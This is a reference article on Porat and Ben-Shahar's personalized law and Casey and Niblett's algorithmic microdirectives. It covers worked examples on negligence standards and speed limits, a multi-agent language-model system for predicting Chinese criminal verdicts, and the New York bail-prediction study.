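# Ariel Porat's Personalized Law and the Debate on Microdirectives and Government by Algorithm

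## Porat's proposal: legal rules set person by person

Under personalized law, commands, rights or sanctions vary with the characteristics of the person they apply to. Two drivers on the same street in the same rain, for example, might have different speed limits because one has poor eyesight or a record of crashes. Ariel Porat, a scholar of contract and tort law at Tel Aviv University and later its president, has worked on the idea since 2014, mostly with Omri Ben-Shahar of the University of Chicago. The proposal is part of a wider debate on government by algorithm. The most similar idea in that debate is Anthony Casey and Anthony Niblett's account of microdirectives, which are specific commands that an algorithm derives from a lawmaker's general objective.

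The debate builds on an older question in legal theory, whether laws should be rules or standards. A lawmaker sets the content of a rule, such as a posted speed limit, before people act. A standard is worded generally, such as "drive reasonably", and a judge decides afterwards what it required. *Rules versus Standards* (Kaplow 1992) compares the costs of the two. Rules usually cost more to create, since someone has to work out in advance what speed suits each kind of road. Standards cost more afterwards, because every driver has to guess what a court would call reasonable and the court has to decide this for each accident.

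A rule also forbids some harmless conduct (overinclusion) and permits some dangerous conduct (underinclusion). A speed limit of 30 miles per hour forbids driving at 35 on an empty, dry road at dawn, where that speed may be harmless, and permits driving at 30 in fog outside a school. A standard avoids both faults in principle, but drivers learn exactly what it requires only after a crash. Kaplow argued that, for this reason, conduct tends to follow rules more closely than standards.

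Kaplow (2012), in *General Characteristics of Rules*, separated when a law gets its content from how finely it distinguishes between kinds of behavior. Both rules and standards can be crude or elaborate. Porat's project concerns the second question. He would make both rules and standards distinguish between persons, and the main burden of doing so is obtaining the necessary information.

### Default rules and disclosures

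Porat began with default rules, which are the least binding laws because they apply only when people haven't chosen something else. An important one is the statute that divides the estate of a person who dies without a will, which it does the same way for everyone. Porat and Strahilevitz, in *Personalizing Default Rules and Disclosure with Big Data* (2014), doubted that one division could suit everyone. In the studies they cited, 55% of married fathers left all their property to their spouse, compared with 34% of married mothers. Husbands left about 80% of their estates to their widows, and wives left about 40% to their widowers. A likely reason is that widowers more often remarry and spend on the children of the second marriage. Porat used the same example in a 2019 conference talk, *Personalization of the Law*, with different figures but a gap in the same direction. A legislature could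 therefore write one default for men and another for women, and anyone who disliked the result could still make a will.

Porat and his co-author, Lior Strahilevitz of the University of Chicago, considered a default based on sex alone imprecise and possibly morally objectionable. Their more ambitious version uses many factors at once. A small part of the population, whom they call "guinea pigs", receives extensive information about the available terms and plenty of time to choose among them. Everyone else gets, as a default, the terms chosen by the guinea pigs whose personality, demographic traits and observed behavior most resemble their own. In inheritance, the guinea pigs are people who wrote wills. When someone died without a will, a court would use the wills of the guinea pigs who most resembled that person as a template.

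This works only if people who write wills want much the same things as similar people who do not. Porat and Strahilevitz made a simple form of that assumption and said that it needed testing. There was reason to test it, because earlier research had found that people who die without a will are on average younger and poorer than those who leave one.

Default terms matter mostly because few people change them, although anyone can. In his talk, Porat compared organ donation in Germany, where the default was no donation and about 10% donated, with Austria, where the default was donation and about 90% did. He also applied the method to breach of contract. A buyer with a strong attachment to a particular house could have a default right to the house itself, while a buyer who sees it as an investment would get money. A right to the house burdens the seller more, so the price might differ too. Consumers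 could look at their own profile, correct it, or opt out of personalization.

Porat would also tailor mandatory disclosure to each person. Ben-Shahar had argued in a book with Carl Schneider that such disclosure is mostly a waste of money. Porat replied that people skip warnings because most of the warnings don't apply to them. A phone app could show the buyer of a drug only the warnings that match her age and health, including whether she is pregnant. A doctor could use a hospital computer to determine whether a patient should hear a little, a moderate amount or a lot about the risks of treatment, and the law might shield a doctor who followed its recommendation from liability.

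### The "reasonable you"

Unlike default rules, negligence law does not let people opt out. Someone who injures another person by taking less care than the law requires must pay compensation. The required level of care is that of the "reasonable person", an imagined member of the community with ordinary prudence. In *Vaughan v. Menlove* (1837), a defendant of limited intellect who had caused a fire asked an English court to apply a less demanding standard to him. The court refused, reasoning that liability would then vary like "the length of the foot of each individual". The American judge Oliver Wendell Holmes later defended the uniform standard by arguing that a person's powers and limitations are impossible to measure. In *Personalizing Negligence Law*, Ben-Shahar and Porat (2016) treated this as a practical objection that better data could weaken.

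Courts already make exceptions. They compare a child with a careful child of the same age, intelligence and experience, and a medical specialist with other specialists. But the exceptions are not systematic. Courts generally make no allowance for a mentally disabled adult who injures someone. A lack of skill rarely lowers the standard of care. Special skill can raise it, although a Maryland court declined to raise it for a professional racing driver.

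Ben-Shahar and Porat would go much further. Their example is a 65-year-old man driving at 35 miles per hour when a child runs into the street after a ball. A court today asks whether that speed was reasonable for the average driver. If the average driver could brake in time often enough, the man is not negligent. A crude first step toward personalization would be to compare him with other 65-year-old drivers, whose reactions may be slower. The court could then consider his own driving record, as insurers do when they set premiums, and then his eyesight, his appetite for risk, and how careful he is in the rest of his life. Eventually the court would ask what was reasonable for a driver with exactly these traits, a standard Ben-Shahar and Porat call the "reasonable you". Under this standard, he could be negligent at a speed that is acceptable for most drivers.

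The authors define skill as how cheaply a person can take a precaution, and riskiness as how likely the person is to cause harm at a given level of precaution. To separate the two, they imagine an accident that would cost the victim $100. For an average person, low care costs $6 and leaves a 22% chance of the accident, medium care costs $16 and leaves 10%, and high care costs $26 and leaves 2%. The social cost is the cost of care plus the expected harm, so medium care has the lowest social cost, at $16 + $10 = $26. Skilled people pay half as much as the average person for each level of care, and unskilled people pay one and a half times as much. Safe people have half the average chance of an accident at each level, and risky people have one and a half times the average.

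| Social cost at each level of care | Average | Skilled | Unskilled | Safe | Risky |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low care | $28 | $25 | $31 (lowest) | $17 (lowest) | $39 |
| Medium care | $26 (lowest) | $18 | $34 | $21 | $31 |
| High care | $28 | $15 (lowest) | $41 | $27 | $29 (lowest) |

The best single standard for everybody is medium care, at an average cost of $26. With equal numbers of skilled and unskilled people, separate standards reduce the average cost to $23, and the same holds for equal numbers of safe and risky people. Skilled people and risky people should take high care, while unskilled people and safe people should take low care. In this example, the standard should change only when a person's cost of care is more than 20% above or below the average, or when the person's risk is more than 25% above the average or more than about 17% below it.

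Charles Korsmo, a legal scholar whom Ben-Shahar and Porat cite, objected that a model of this kind seems to let bad drivers go faster than good ones. They answer that there is usually more than one precaution. A driver who cannot master a complicated safety device need not install it, but she is riskier without it, so she has to take more of another precaution, such as slowing down. Where only one precaution exists, her difficulty in taking it lowers the level required of her and her greater risk raises it, so the result depends on which effect is stronger.

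The saving of $3 is also somewhat high, because it assumes that everyone obeys the uniform standard. If a negligent person pays only for the extra harm caused by her lack of care, an unskilled person does better to ignore the medium standard. Low care costs her $9 and expected liability $12, for a total of $21, while medium care would cost her $24. Safe people have the same incentive. Both groups therefore already behave as a personalized standard would require, and Ben-Shahar and Porat accept that only the conduct of skilled and risky people would change. By their figures, the average saving then falls to $1.50 where people differ in skill and to $1 where they differ in risk. This small saving would have to cover the cost of data, experts and longer trials.

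Legal standards affect how much people drive and whether they become more skilled, as well as how carefully they drive. A driver who meets the standard is not liable for the accidents that still happen, so she has too little reason to drive less. Lowering the standard for an unskilled driver from medium to low makes this worse, because it raises the expected harm she can cause without liability from $10 to $22. Stricter duties for skilled people also discourage others from acquiring skill, while lighter duties for safe people encourage others to become safer. Skill-based standards make the risk to victims less equal as well. Victims face a 2% chance of harm from one driver and 22% from another, instead of 10% from each under a uniform standard. Risk-based standards narrow the gap, changing the chances from 5% and 15% to 11% and 3%. For these reasons, the authors find risk-based standards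 easier to defend and are most favorable to stricter standards for risky people.

Ben-Shahar and Porat say that personalization makes it easier for people to know their own standard in advance, since most drivers know their own eyesight and reflexes better than they know the population average. This answer is incomplete because, as they admit, a driver would still have to foresee what a court with imperfect data would conclude about him. They also admit that new drivers may not know their abilities and that others overrate theirs. So they suggest a cruder version with three levels, in which one driver may go no faster than 15 miles per hour, another 20 and a third 25. If an authority told each driver his limit beforehand, the standard would become a rule and most of the guesswork would disappear.

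Another suggestion addresses the problem that courts may not know how skilled a defendant is. The court would presume that every defendant is highly skilled unless the defendant proved otherwise. Less skilled defendants would then have a reason to offer evidence, though some would have to reveal medical or psychological facts that could hurt them at work.

### From negligence to the rest of the law

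*Personalized Law* (Ben-Shahar and Porat, 2021) extended the idea well beyond accidents. It distinguishes contextualization, the "old precision law", from personalization, the "new precision law". Contextualization fits a law to the circumstances of an act, regardless of who is acting. For example, drivers must go slower on a dark, wet night, and a dangerous product must carry a stronger warning. Lawmakers and judges have always done this. Personalization also takes into account the person's characteristics, which courts have mostly treated as irrelevant.

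In *What Is Personalized Law?*, a 2022 summary of the book, Ben-Shahar wrote that the method "could advance any goal of any law". Protective laws would direct protection to the people who need it most, safety laws would place burdens on those who can do the most good by bearing them, and criminal laws would weigh each person's culpability. This is plausible as a claim about method, since personalization has no goal of its own, but it also means that its effects depend on which goal the lawmaker picks.

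Many consumer protection laws let a buyer cancel certain purchases within a fixed period. Ben-Shahar and Porat, in *Personalizing Mandatory Rules in Contract Law* (2019), pointed out that 72 hours may be useless to a confused borrower with a complicated loan, while two weeks is more than an experienced online shopper needs. In their numerical example, Consumer A values a modest right to withdraw at $8, but she returns goods so often, or in such poor shape, that it costs the seller $10. Consumer B values the same right at $6 and costs the seller $2. A stronger right is worth $12 to A and costs $20, and is worth $10 to B and costs $4. If both must have the same right, the modest one is best, with a total gain of $2. If the law can treat them separately, the total gain rises to $6 by giving B the stronger right and A none, even though A values the protection more.

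Ben-Shahar and Porat chose these numbers to make a point about efficiency, and they note that personalization also ends a hidden subsidy. At a uniform price of $6 for the modest right, B pays three times what her protection costs and A pays too little. Still, the result is in tension with their later book, in which they promise stronger protections for the most vulnerable consumers. The difference lies in the objective. A vulnerable consumer who is expensive to protect may lose her protection if lawmakers want the largest total gain from contracts, whereas she gets more of it, at someone else's expense, if they want protection to follow need.

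Age limits are a simpler case. A fixed drinking or driving age is a poor proxy for recklessness, since some people are reckless at thirty and others are sensible at seventeen. Ben-Shahar would let the age vary with each person's safety score. The scheme could be crude, with a high, a medium and a low age for buying alcohol, or fine enough to give each person their own age. Loan disclosures could also vary by person, in content and reading difficulty. In Verfassungsblog's *Personalized Law and Social Media* (2023), Ben-Shahar wrote that the choice between crude and fine rules depends on the quality of the information, and that rough data justify only a few broad categories. He wrote that the book's scenario, in which every citizen has their own rule, was the extreme case.

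Some fines are already set this way. Finland punishes some offenses with "day fines", which depend on the offender's daily disposable income, so a rich driver pays more than a poor one for the same offense. UChicago News' *Could personalized laws help create a more equal society?*, an article about the book, gives them as an existing example. Toivonen, Ketola and Haapio (2025), in *Transforming Norms*, add a second Finnish example, in which the "age, status and circumstances" of people deep in debt affect their eligibility for debt relief. Both examples show that a legal system can treat people differently by design and still function. They show less about algorithms. A day fine depends on one fact, income, which the state can look up and the offender can check, and setting it doesn't require predicting how anyone will behave.

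### Limits the authors accept

Ben-Shahar lists several areas where the method should not be used, or should be used cautiously. It suits public and constitutional law poorly because rights in those fields are worth far more to society than to the person who holds them. It would make little sense, for example, to allot free speech according to how much each speaker enjoys speaking. Laws that protect reputation, relationships, family life, privacy and mental health are hard to personalize because the relevant facts are sensitive and difficult to verify. The same worry applies to the 2016 article, in which Ben-Shahar and Porat were willing to let courts use brain scans as evidence that a defendant is impulsive or aggressive. Ben-Shahar also accepts that the law must not label people dangerous because of past discrimination against them, and the book has chapters on equal protection, social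 coordination and the manipulation of personal data.

Ben-Shahar has changed his mind about one source of data. The book recommended social media as a rich record of what people like and do, but writing alone in Verfassungsblog, he called that argument a bit hasty. People click and post on impulse, so their profiles may help to predict impulsive conduct such as bad driving or rash purchases. They reveal much less about decisions that people think over, and he gave wills as an example. A court dividing an estate under the 2014 proposal would therefore have to choose carefully which personal data it used.

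The *Jerusalem Review of Legal Studies* discussed the book in its June 2024 issue. *The Political Economy of Personalized Law* (2024), a comment in that issue, argues that uniform rules protect minorities and make injustice easier to detect. An article by Ben-Shahar and Porat (2024) follows the comment.

Porat told UChicago News that any adoption has to be gradual and limited at first to areas with reliable and relevant data about how people differ. In his talk, he advised lawmakers to begin with the easiest cases. Default rules look like the best candidates, because a person the algorithm has misjudged can choose something else, unlike a driver given the wrong speed limit.

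## Casey and Niblett's microdirectives, compared with Porat's account

Porat would start with default rules and extend personalization slowly. Anthony Casey of the University of Chicago and Anthony Niblett of the University of Toronto expect a much larger change. In *The Death of Rules and Standards* (2017), they describe personalized default rules as "only a small part of a larger trend" toward laws that adapt to any situation. They argue that lawmakers will eventually not have to choose between rules and standards, because machines will send people microdirectives that have the advantages of both.

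### From an objective to a command

A legislature that regulated speed with microdirectives would enact only a goal, such as a balance between safety and travel time. Machines would turn the goal into a huge catalog of specific rules, select the one that fits the driver and the moment, and show it to her, perhaps on the dashboard. In an example from Casey and Niblett's 2017 article, which Eliot (2020) quotes at length in *Robustness and Overcoming Brittleness of AI-Enabled Legal Micro-Directives*, a driver with twelve years of experience might have a limit of 51.2 miles per hour on a rainy Tuesday at 3:27 p.m. The limit changes with the conditions without any change to the statute. Lawmakers still choose the goal, much as a passenger in a self-driving car chooses the destination and leaves the route to the car.

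The catalog grows very quickly. Robinson (2017), in *A Normative Evaluation of Algorithmic Law*, imagines a speed limit that depends on the hour, three grades of weather, five types of road and three grades of driving history. These four factors alone produce 24 × 3 × 5 × 3 = 1,080 combinations, far more than a legislature would write out. The algorithm would also revise its predictions as new data came in, so limits might rise over the years as cars became safer. Casey and Niblett accept that frequent changes create losers and may discourage investments that depend on the law. They answer that the machine can count these losses before it changes a command, though it can do so only if someone has found a way to measure them.

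Casey and Niblett's *A Framework for the New Personalization of Law* (2019) explains the idea with four ways of controlling an intersection. (The essay discloses that Niblett co-founded the legal AI company Blue J Legal.) A yield sign is a standard, since drivers have to judge for themselves whether it is safe to go. A stop sign is a clumsy rule that makes everyone stop, even when the other road is empty. A traffic light gives different commands at different times, but an ordinary one can still hold a driver at red with nobody else around. A smart traffic light collects data and adjusts its signal to the traffic. A driver couldn't understand the full set of conditions behind that signal, including weather, time of day and the distance to other vehicles, but she sees only red or green. A law can therefore become much more complicated without becoming harder to follow, as long as a machine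 translates it into simple commands.

### Why the choice between rules and standards might disappear

Legislatures already combine rules and standards to offset the weaknesses of each. The Michigan Legislature's *Speed Restrictions* contain a general duty, the "basic speed law", alongside fixed limits such as 25 miles per hour in a business district and 15 in a mobile home park. Casey and Niblett argue that easy prediction removes the main weakness of rules, the work of fitting them to every situation in advance, and that instant communication removes the uncertainty of standards.

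One of Casey and Niblett's examples, which Robinson quotes, concerns an algorithm that predicts whether a patient needs surgery. If its predictions are poor, the regulator should ignore them, keep a standard, and decide each doctor's liability case by case. If they are accurate, they can provide the content of the law. The doctor then receives a directive for each patient and knows that she will not be liable if she follows it. The algorithm only has to be good enough that microdirectives, including their errors, cost less than traditional rules or standards.

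This makes the argument more modest than the title of the 2017 article, because the result of the comparison may differ between areas of law. Microdirectives also shift some costs, since lawmakers spend less on drafting and trials but more on collecting data, testing predictions and stating the goal. By Kaplow's definitions, a microdirective is still a rule because its content is fixed before the person acts, though it is more detailed than any rule a legislature could write by hand.

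John McGinnis, a legal scholar, draws almost the opposite conclusion from the same technology. In Law & Liberty's *Rules, Standards, and the Era of Computation*, he argues that better legal search and prediction make standards more attractive by reducing uncertainty, their main disadvantage. He uses the example of Montana, which once replaced its numerical speed limit with a duty to drive at a reasonable speed. If a Montana driver could use software to reliably predict what speed a court would accept, she would have much of the certainty of a posted limit, and the legislature would not need to enact a catalog of rules.

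Casey and Niblett think microdirectives could develop in a similar way without legislation. Private software that predicts what the law requires could become the industry standard, as Robinson explains, and courts might then treat failing to consult it as unreasonable in itself. The two views would then differ little in practice, because people would follow the software's advice whether or not a legislature had given it legal force.

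### A speed limit calculated from an objective

A legislature can adopt a limit of 55 miles per hour without deciding whether it wants fewer accidents, faster journeys or less pollution, but an algorithm cannot calculate a limit until someone makes that decision. Casey and Niblett point out that an algorithm designed only to minimize accidents would set the speed limit at zero. The lawmaker therefore has to state all the competing aims and give each a weight. Until she does, nobody can tell whether a command is a mistake, in the sense of failing to achieve the objective.

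The following illustration is this reference's own. Suppose the law aims to minimize the cost of each kilometer driven:

w/v + r·v²

Here v is speed, w is the value of an hour of the driver's time and r measures the driver's risk. The first term is the cost of time, which falls as speed rises. The second is the expected cost of accidents, which in this model rises with the square of speed. The total is lowest where a small increase in speed saves exactly as much time cost as it adds in accident cost, so that w/v² = 2rv. Solving for speed gives:

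v = (w/2r)^(1/3)

Suppose w is $20 an hour and r is set so that driver A's limit on a dry road is 120 km/h. At that speed, each kilometer costs about 17 cents in time and 8 cents in expected accidents. Driver B has twice the risk. Doubling r divides the limit by the cube root of two, so B's limit is about 95 km/h. If rain doubles both drivers' risk, the limits fall to about 95 km/h for A and 76 km/h for B.

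If w is zero, the formula gives everyone a limit of zero, however good the data on drivers and weather. If the lawmaker doubles w, A's limit on a dry road rises to about 151. The limit therefore depends on the value placed on time as much as on the risk the algorithm predicts. The lawmaker would also have to decide whether w may differ between people, since valuing a surgeon's hour above a student's would let the surgeon drive faster at the same risk.

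The table compares four kinds of law on this road. It assumes that A and B drive equal distances, half in rain, and that both obey the law. The standard is the ordinary negligence standard, which accounts for the weather but requires the same care from both drivers.

| Form of law | A, dry | A, rain | B, dry | B, rain | When the driver learns the limit | Average cost per km |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
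| Best uniform rule | 92 | 92 | 92 | 92 | Before driving, from a sign | 32.8 cents |
| Standard for the average driver | 105 | 83 | 105 | 83 | After an accident, from a court | 32.3 cents, if drivers guess correctly |
| Personalized rule, same in all weather | 105 | 105 | 83 | 83 | Before driving, from the licensing authority | 32.3 cents |
| Microdirective | 120 | 95 | 95 | 76 | While driving, from the dashboard | 31.9 cents |

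Microdirectives save less than one cent per kilometer (under 3%) compared with the best uniform rule. The saving is small because the total cost changes little when a driver is slightly above or below the best speed, and it would be larger if drivers differed more. About half of the saving comes from adjusting the limit to the weather, which requires no personal data. Heavy Duty Trucking's *Wyoming To Drop Speed Limit On Part of I-80* (2008) described such a plan, with electronic signs that could lower a winter limit of 65 miles per hour to as little as 35 for everyone.

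Errors can easily eliminate the other half. If the algorithm misclassifies B as A on a dry road and allows B to drive at 120, the cost rises by almost two cents per kilometer. If it misclassified more than about 24% of drivers, a limit that varied only with the weather would be cheaper. A well-designed algorithm would adjust for its own errors by setting the limits for A and B closer together, but the benefit of personalization would shrink accordingly.

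### When the command arrives

The dashboard in this example shows the limit before the driver has to act on it. Casey and Niblett treat this timing as a choice lawmakers have to make in each area of law. They distinguish when a person learns what the law requires from when the government commits to that requirement.

Under a standard, both moments come after the act, and the government can abuse its freedom to decide late, for example by punishing someone it dislikes. A microdirective can reach the person as soon as the relevant data about her and her situation exist. The government can commit itself even earlier by fixing the objective and the algorithm and barring officials from changing the result after the act. The result may still depend on facts that nobody knew when the law was passed, such as the rain on that Tuesday.

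Sending commands in advance works only if the facts are available in time. Casey and Niblett therefore expect personalization to succeed first where machines can quickly gather complex information and reduce it to a simple message. Their examples include food and drug safety, securities, workplace safety and consumer law.

Advance notice helps people who want to evade the law. A taxpayer who knows the exact rule can arrange her affairs to comply with its wording while defeating its purpose. A vague standard makes this harder, but it also lets the government turn against taxpayers who acted in good faith. Casey and Niblett's partial solution is delayed revelation, which they take from a 1999 article by the legal scholar Saul Levmore. The government fixes the content of the law before the taxpayer acts but reveals it only afterwards. For example, a tax authority could deposit an algorithm for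 detecting sham transactions with an independent body in January, publish only its general aim, and apply it to the year's transactions in December. Taxpayers could not search the algorithm for loopholes, and the authority could not rewrite it to catch a particular taxpayer.

Casey and Niblett recommend this only where evasion is a greater concern than uncertainty, because the taxpayer still doesn't know what the law requires. Honest taxpayers, too, lose the advance notice that makes microdirectives attractive, and they would need some way to check that the authority had applied the algorithm it deposited.

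People can also change themselves to get a better command. Barry, Hatfield and Kominers imagine a health system that treats sicker patients first. One patient starts drinking because moving up the queue helps him more than becoming sicker hurts him, which leaves everyone else in the queue worse off. Casey and Niblett note that such responses are sometimes desirable. Drivers who opted into safer behavior could get green lights or open lanes, much as car-poolers already get high-occupancy lanes. Where the responses are harmful, delayed revelation would hide the command until it was too late to adapt to it. Ben-Shahar and Porat, whose 2021 book has a chapter on manipulation, focus more on the command's inputs. The safeguards they discuss include relying on characteristics that people cannot change and using many characteristics at once.

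In their 2017 article, Casey and Niblett warned of a "far more dystopian" system in which surgical equipment switches itself off when the algorithm advises against an operation. A doctor would then lose the option of operating despite the directive and defending her decision in court. They wrote that society should deal with the consequences for morality, privacy and autonomy before microdirectives arrive.

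### Where the two accounts differ

Casey and Niblett call the microdirective "the idealized version of a personalized law", but the two proposals are less alike than this suggests because Casey and Niblett use "personalized" more broadly. They apply it to any law that fits the relevant facts more closely, whether those facts concern the person or the situation. Porat and Ben-Shahar use it only for differences between people. For them, the smart traffic lights that Casey and Niblett offer as an early form of microdirective are an example of contextualization, because a careful driver and a reckless one get the same signal. Microdirectives involve both personalization and contextualization. In the speed-limit example, personalization is the difference between A's 120 and B's 95 on a dry road, and contextualization is the drop in A's limit when it rains.

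| | Porat and Ben-Shahar | Casey and Niblett |
|---|---|---|
| What varies | The person, in addition to the circumstances that the law already considers | The whole situation, including the person |
| Is an algorithm essential? | No, although fine distinctions need one | Yes |
| When the command arrives | Before or after the act, depending on the area of law | Usually before the act, but afterwards where evasion is the danger |
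| What judges still do | Apply personalized standards and defaults, with better data | Much less, since the algorithm supplies the content of the law |
| Main obstacle | Whether different treatment is just and equal | Whether people can agree on a measurable objective |

Law can be personalized without an algorithm. Ben-Shahar's scheme of high, medium and low ages for buying alcohol would work with ordinary records. Endicott and Yeung (2021), in *The Death of Law?*, cite the driving test as an existing example, because a human examiner decides whether each applicant drives well enough for a license. Microdirectives, by contrast, depend on an algorithm, because no official could recalculate millions of speed limits every time the weather changed.

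The two proposals also give courts different tasks. A court that applies the "reasonable you" standard still decides after the accident how carefully this driver should have driven. A microdirective settles that question before the accident, so the court only has to determine whether the driver exceeded 51.2 miles per hour. Some disputes would remain, such as whether the algorithm used somebody else's driving record or whether the dashboard was working. Casey and Niblett also consider milder versions, in which an algorithm only advises a human judge.

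People can reject a default but not a speed limit, so an error rate that is tolerable in Porat's safest examples, which are defaults, may be too high for a microdirective. Success with defaults would therefore be weak evidence that binding commands would also work.

In other respects the proposals move in the same direction. Mayson (2022) argues in *But What Is Personalized Law?* that personalized law involves two shifts, one toward rules that aim at a social outcome and another toward specifying more of the law in advance. Neither shift is specifically about differences between people, and Casey and Niblett take both further than Porat does.

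Neither pair regards technology as the hardest problem. Ben-Shahar wrote in 2022 that the biggest questions concern justice and equality, although a year later, in Verfassungsblog, he counted the supply of information among the most pressing concerns. Casey and Niblett expect the greatest difficulty to be disagreement about what the law is for. They differ partly because Porat and Ben-Shahar usually take a law's goal as given and ask whether it justifies treating people differently. But once an algorithm sets the personalized rule, someone has to quantify that goal too. The personalized limits of 105 and 83 in the table depend on the value of w as much as the microdirectives do. A judge who applies a personalized standard without an algorithm can leave that value unstated.

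## Whether aims and predictions can support binding commands

Ben-Shahar and Porat can take a law's goal as given because they see personalization as a way to pursue any goal more precisely. In *The Precision Benefit*, a chapter of their 2021 book, they call the reason "almost trivial". A law that accounts for more of the relevant differences between people fits them better, as custom-made shoes do.

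In *Why Personalized Law?*, Eidenmueller (2022) disputes that the tool is neutral. He argues that its most natural use and best justification is to maximize welfare, since both personalization and welfarism start from individuals' separate interests. He considers welfarism a highly problematic philosophy. In a summary of the essay, he warned that a state that pursued the program without compromise would end as a "totalitarian dystopia". He would give personalized law a limited role and have governments concentrate on the personalization that powerful companies already practice.

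Many of the proposal's examples support him. The negligence table minimizes total cost, and the example of the right to withdraw maximizes total gain. In *Personalized Legal Areas*, another chapter of the book, criminal sanctions depend on what it takes to deter each offender, although in Ben-Shahar's 2022 summary criminal law weighs culpability. Deterrence and culpability can conflict, because an impulsive offender may be less to blame than a calculating one and still need a heavier threat to be deterred. Welfare is the easiest aim to personalize for, but not the only one. Finland's day fines, for example, can be defended as making punishment equally burdensome for rich and poor, whether or not total welfare rises.

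Hellgardt (2026), in *Ethical Perspectives on Personalized Law*, distinguishes laws that regulate from laws that balance private interests. When the state regulates, it pursues one politically chosen goal for everybody and varies only the instrument. To get young people to accept jobs, for instance, it might threaten one person with a fine and offer another an extra paid holiday. Contract and consumer law instead settle conflicts between two parties, so a rule fitted to one of them may just shift the burden to the other. Hellgardt concludes that such rules would have to take both parties' characteristics into account. The lawmaker must also decide how much each side's interests count before it is clear what would make such a rule more precise.

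In *Tailoring ex Machina*, Klass (2022) doubts that lawmakers could decide the law's goals in advance and then leave statisticians and computer scientists to work out how to achieve them. People usually find out what they want while working out how to get it, and they drop some goals along the way. Klass thinks algorithmic lawmaking is incompatible with this kind of reasoning.

That conclusion seems too strong, because lawmakers could inspect the commands before enacting them. If a legislature doubled the value it placed on time and saw how far driver A's limit rose, it might well reconsider that value. Changing the objective after enactment is more awkward, because each change weakens the early commitment that Casey and Niblett rely on to prevent abuse.

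Casey and Niblett's main example of disagreement about aims is criminal sentencing. An algorithm needs data on how blameworthy the offender was if the aim is retribution, and on how people respond to the threat of punishment if the aim is deterrence. The two aims produce different sentences. Casey and Niblett think conventional law may survive where lawmakers cannot agree on the aim.

### Predicting judges instead of choosing an aim

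They also suggest a shortcut, in which an algorithm could learn from past judgments how courts decide a certain kind of case, and the legislature could adopt its predictions as microdirectives. One example is deciding whether a worker is an employee or an independent contractor. This classification affects tax revenue, unemployment and fairness, and it is hard to specify how much weight each should get, but courts have decided many such cases. The shortcut would make decisions more consistent by reducing the effect of unusual judges, but it would add no new personalization.

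Casey and Niblett acknowledge four weaknesses in using an algorithm to predict judgments. Old judgments are a poor guide once the purpose of a law has shifted. The algorithm keeps any bias that most judges share. If its predictions replace judgments, there will be few new cases and the law will stop developing. And some areas of law produce too little litigation for the algorithm to learn from.

*VERDICT* (Liao, Qin and colleagues, 2026) presents a system for Chinese criminal cases that draws on the microdirective idea. The system predicts the applicable article of the criminal law, the charge and the prison term from a description of the facts. Five language-model agents imitate a court panel. A clerk extracts the key facts, an assistant looks up statutes, and a judge drafts an opinion. A supervisor checks the draft against the statutes, similar precedents and a store of "micro-directives",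 and can send it back for up to three rounds. A presiding judge then gives the verdict.

The system writes the micro-directives itself. When it predicts a case correctly, it stores the facts, reasoning and verdict. Once it has enough cases with the same outcome, a language model summarizes what they have in common as a rough directive, then adds conditions and exceptions by comparing cases that share a charge but differ in their reasoning. The system raises a directive's confidence level when the directive helps to verify a verdict, lowers it when the directive fails, and deletes the directive if the level falls too low.

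In one test case, a man who felt provoked by a stranger's look hit him with a beer bottle at a public barbecue stall. The first draft treated this as intentional injury. The supervisor rejected that draft because a directive linked public places and venting anger to a different offense, picking quarrels. The revised answer matched the court's.

Liao and colleagues tested the system on 8,199 cases decided after January 1, 2025, when their models' training data had already ended. They also removed parts of the system to measure what each contributed.

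| Correct predictions on the 2025 cases | Law article | Charge | Range of prison term |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full system | 90.6% | 85.8% | 45.7% |
| Without micro-directives | 88.5% | 84.3% | 45.1% |
| Without any memory of past cases | 86.6% | 81.3% | 44.7% |

The system did better than all nine methods the authors compared it with on these cases, but it placed fewer than half of the prison terms in the right range. The micro-directives added about two percentage points for the law article and less than one for the prison term. The core model is small, so a larger one might do better. Still, Casey and Niblett expected the most trouble in sentencing, and a system trained on the decisions of judges with different aims has no single pattern to learn.

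Unlike Casey and Niblett's micro-directives, these go to the supervising agent, telling it how to read a statute, and citizens don't see them. Regular updating helps with changes in the law, but the system archives a case only when its verdict matches the real court's, so it needs human judges to keep deciding cases. The 2025 test excluded articles and charges that were missing from an older dataset, so it is weak evidence about rarely litigated law. Liao and colleagues want human judges to review every result.

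### The bail study and later evidence

Bail is a more favorable case for prediction because the law states fairly clearly what the judge should predict. Casey and Niblett rely on *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues, 2017), which used the records of 758,027 defendants arrested in New York City between 2008 and 2013. Judges had to decide whether each defendant would await trial at home or in jail. New York law required them to consider only the risk that the defendant would fail to appear in court, and "crime" in the paper's New York results means failure to appear.

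They trained their algorithm on facts such as the defendant's criminal record and current charge, but not race, and then tested it on defendants whose records they had not used in training. Judges had released 48.5% of the defendants whom the algorithm placed in the riskiest 1%, and 56.3% of those released failed to appear in court.

A full comparison with the judges is harder because the data contain outcomes only for defendants whom judges released. If the algorithm recommends releasing someone whom a judge jailed, nobody can observe whether that person would have missed a court date.

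The authors dealt with this in two ways. One was to compare lenient and strict judges, who saw similar defendants because cases reached them more or less at random. A strict judge should jail the riskiest of the people a lenient judge would release, and the outcomes for those people are known. Compared with the most lenient fifth of judges, stricter judges jailed an extra 13 percentage points of defendants and reduced crime by 18.7%. If they had jailed people in order of predicted risk, they could have achieved the same reduction by jailing only an extra 6.3 points.

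The other way was to fill in the missing outcomes by assuming that jailed defendants would have behaved like released defendants with similar records. On that assumption, the algorithm could have reduced crime by 24.7% without jailing more people, or jailed 41.8% fewer people without increasing crime. These estimates would be too optimistic if judges jailed people for good reasons missing from the records, such as threatening behavior in court. Kleinberg and colleagues found broadly similar results under fairly extreme assumptions about such hidden facts, and in national data on 151,461 felony defendants.

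Even here, a lawmaker still has to decide whether to aim for less crime, fewer people in jail, or some mixture of the two. The algorithm can only reduce how much of one goal the lawmaker gives up for the other.

One result supports the shortcut of predicting what judges would decide. The researchers trained another algorithm to imitate the judges' release decisions, and it outperformed the judges by a wide margin. The researchers suggest that distractions, such as a judge's mood or a defendant's appearance, influence the algorithm less than they influence judges.

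These figures come from simulations using data more than a decade old. Later work has mostly confirmed that algorithms predict better than people, with some exceptions. Lin, Jung and colleagues (2020), in *The limits of human predictions of recidivism*, found that people and algorithms predicted reoffending about equally well in one dataset, while algorithms did better in three others.

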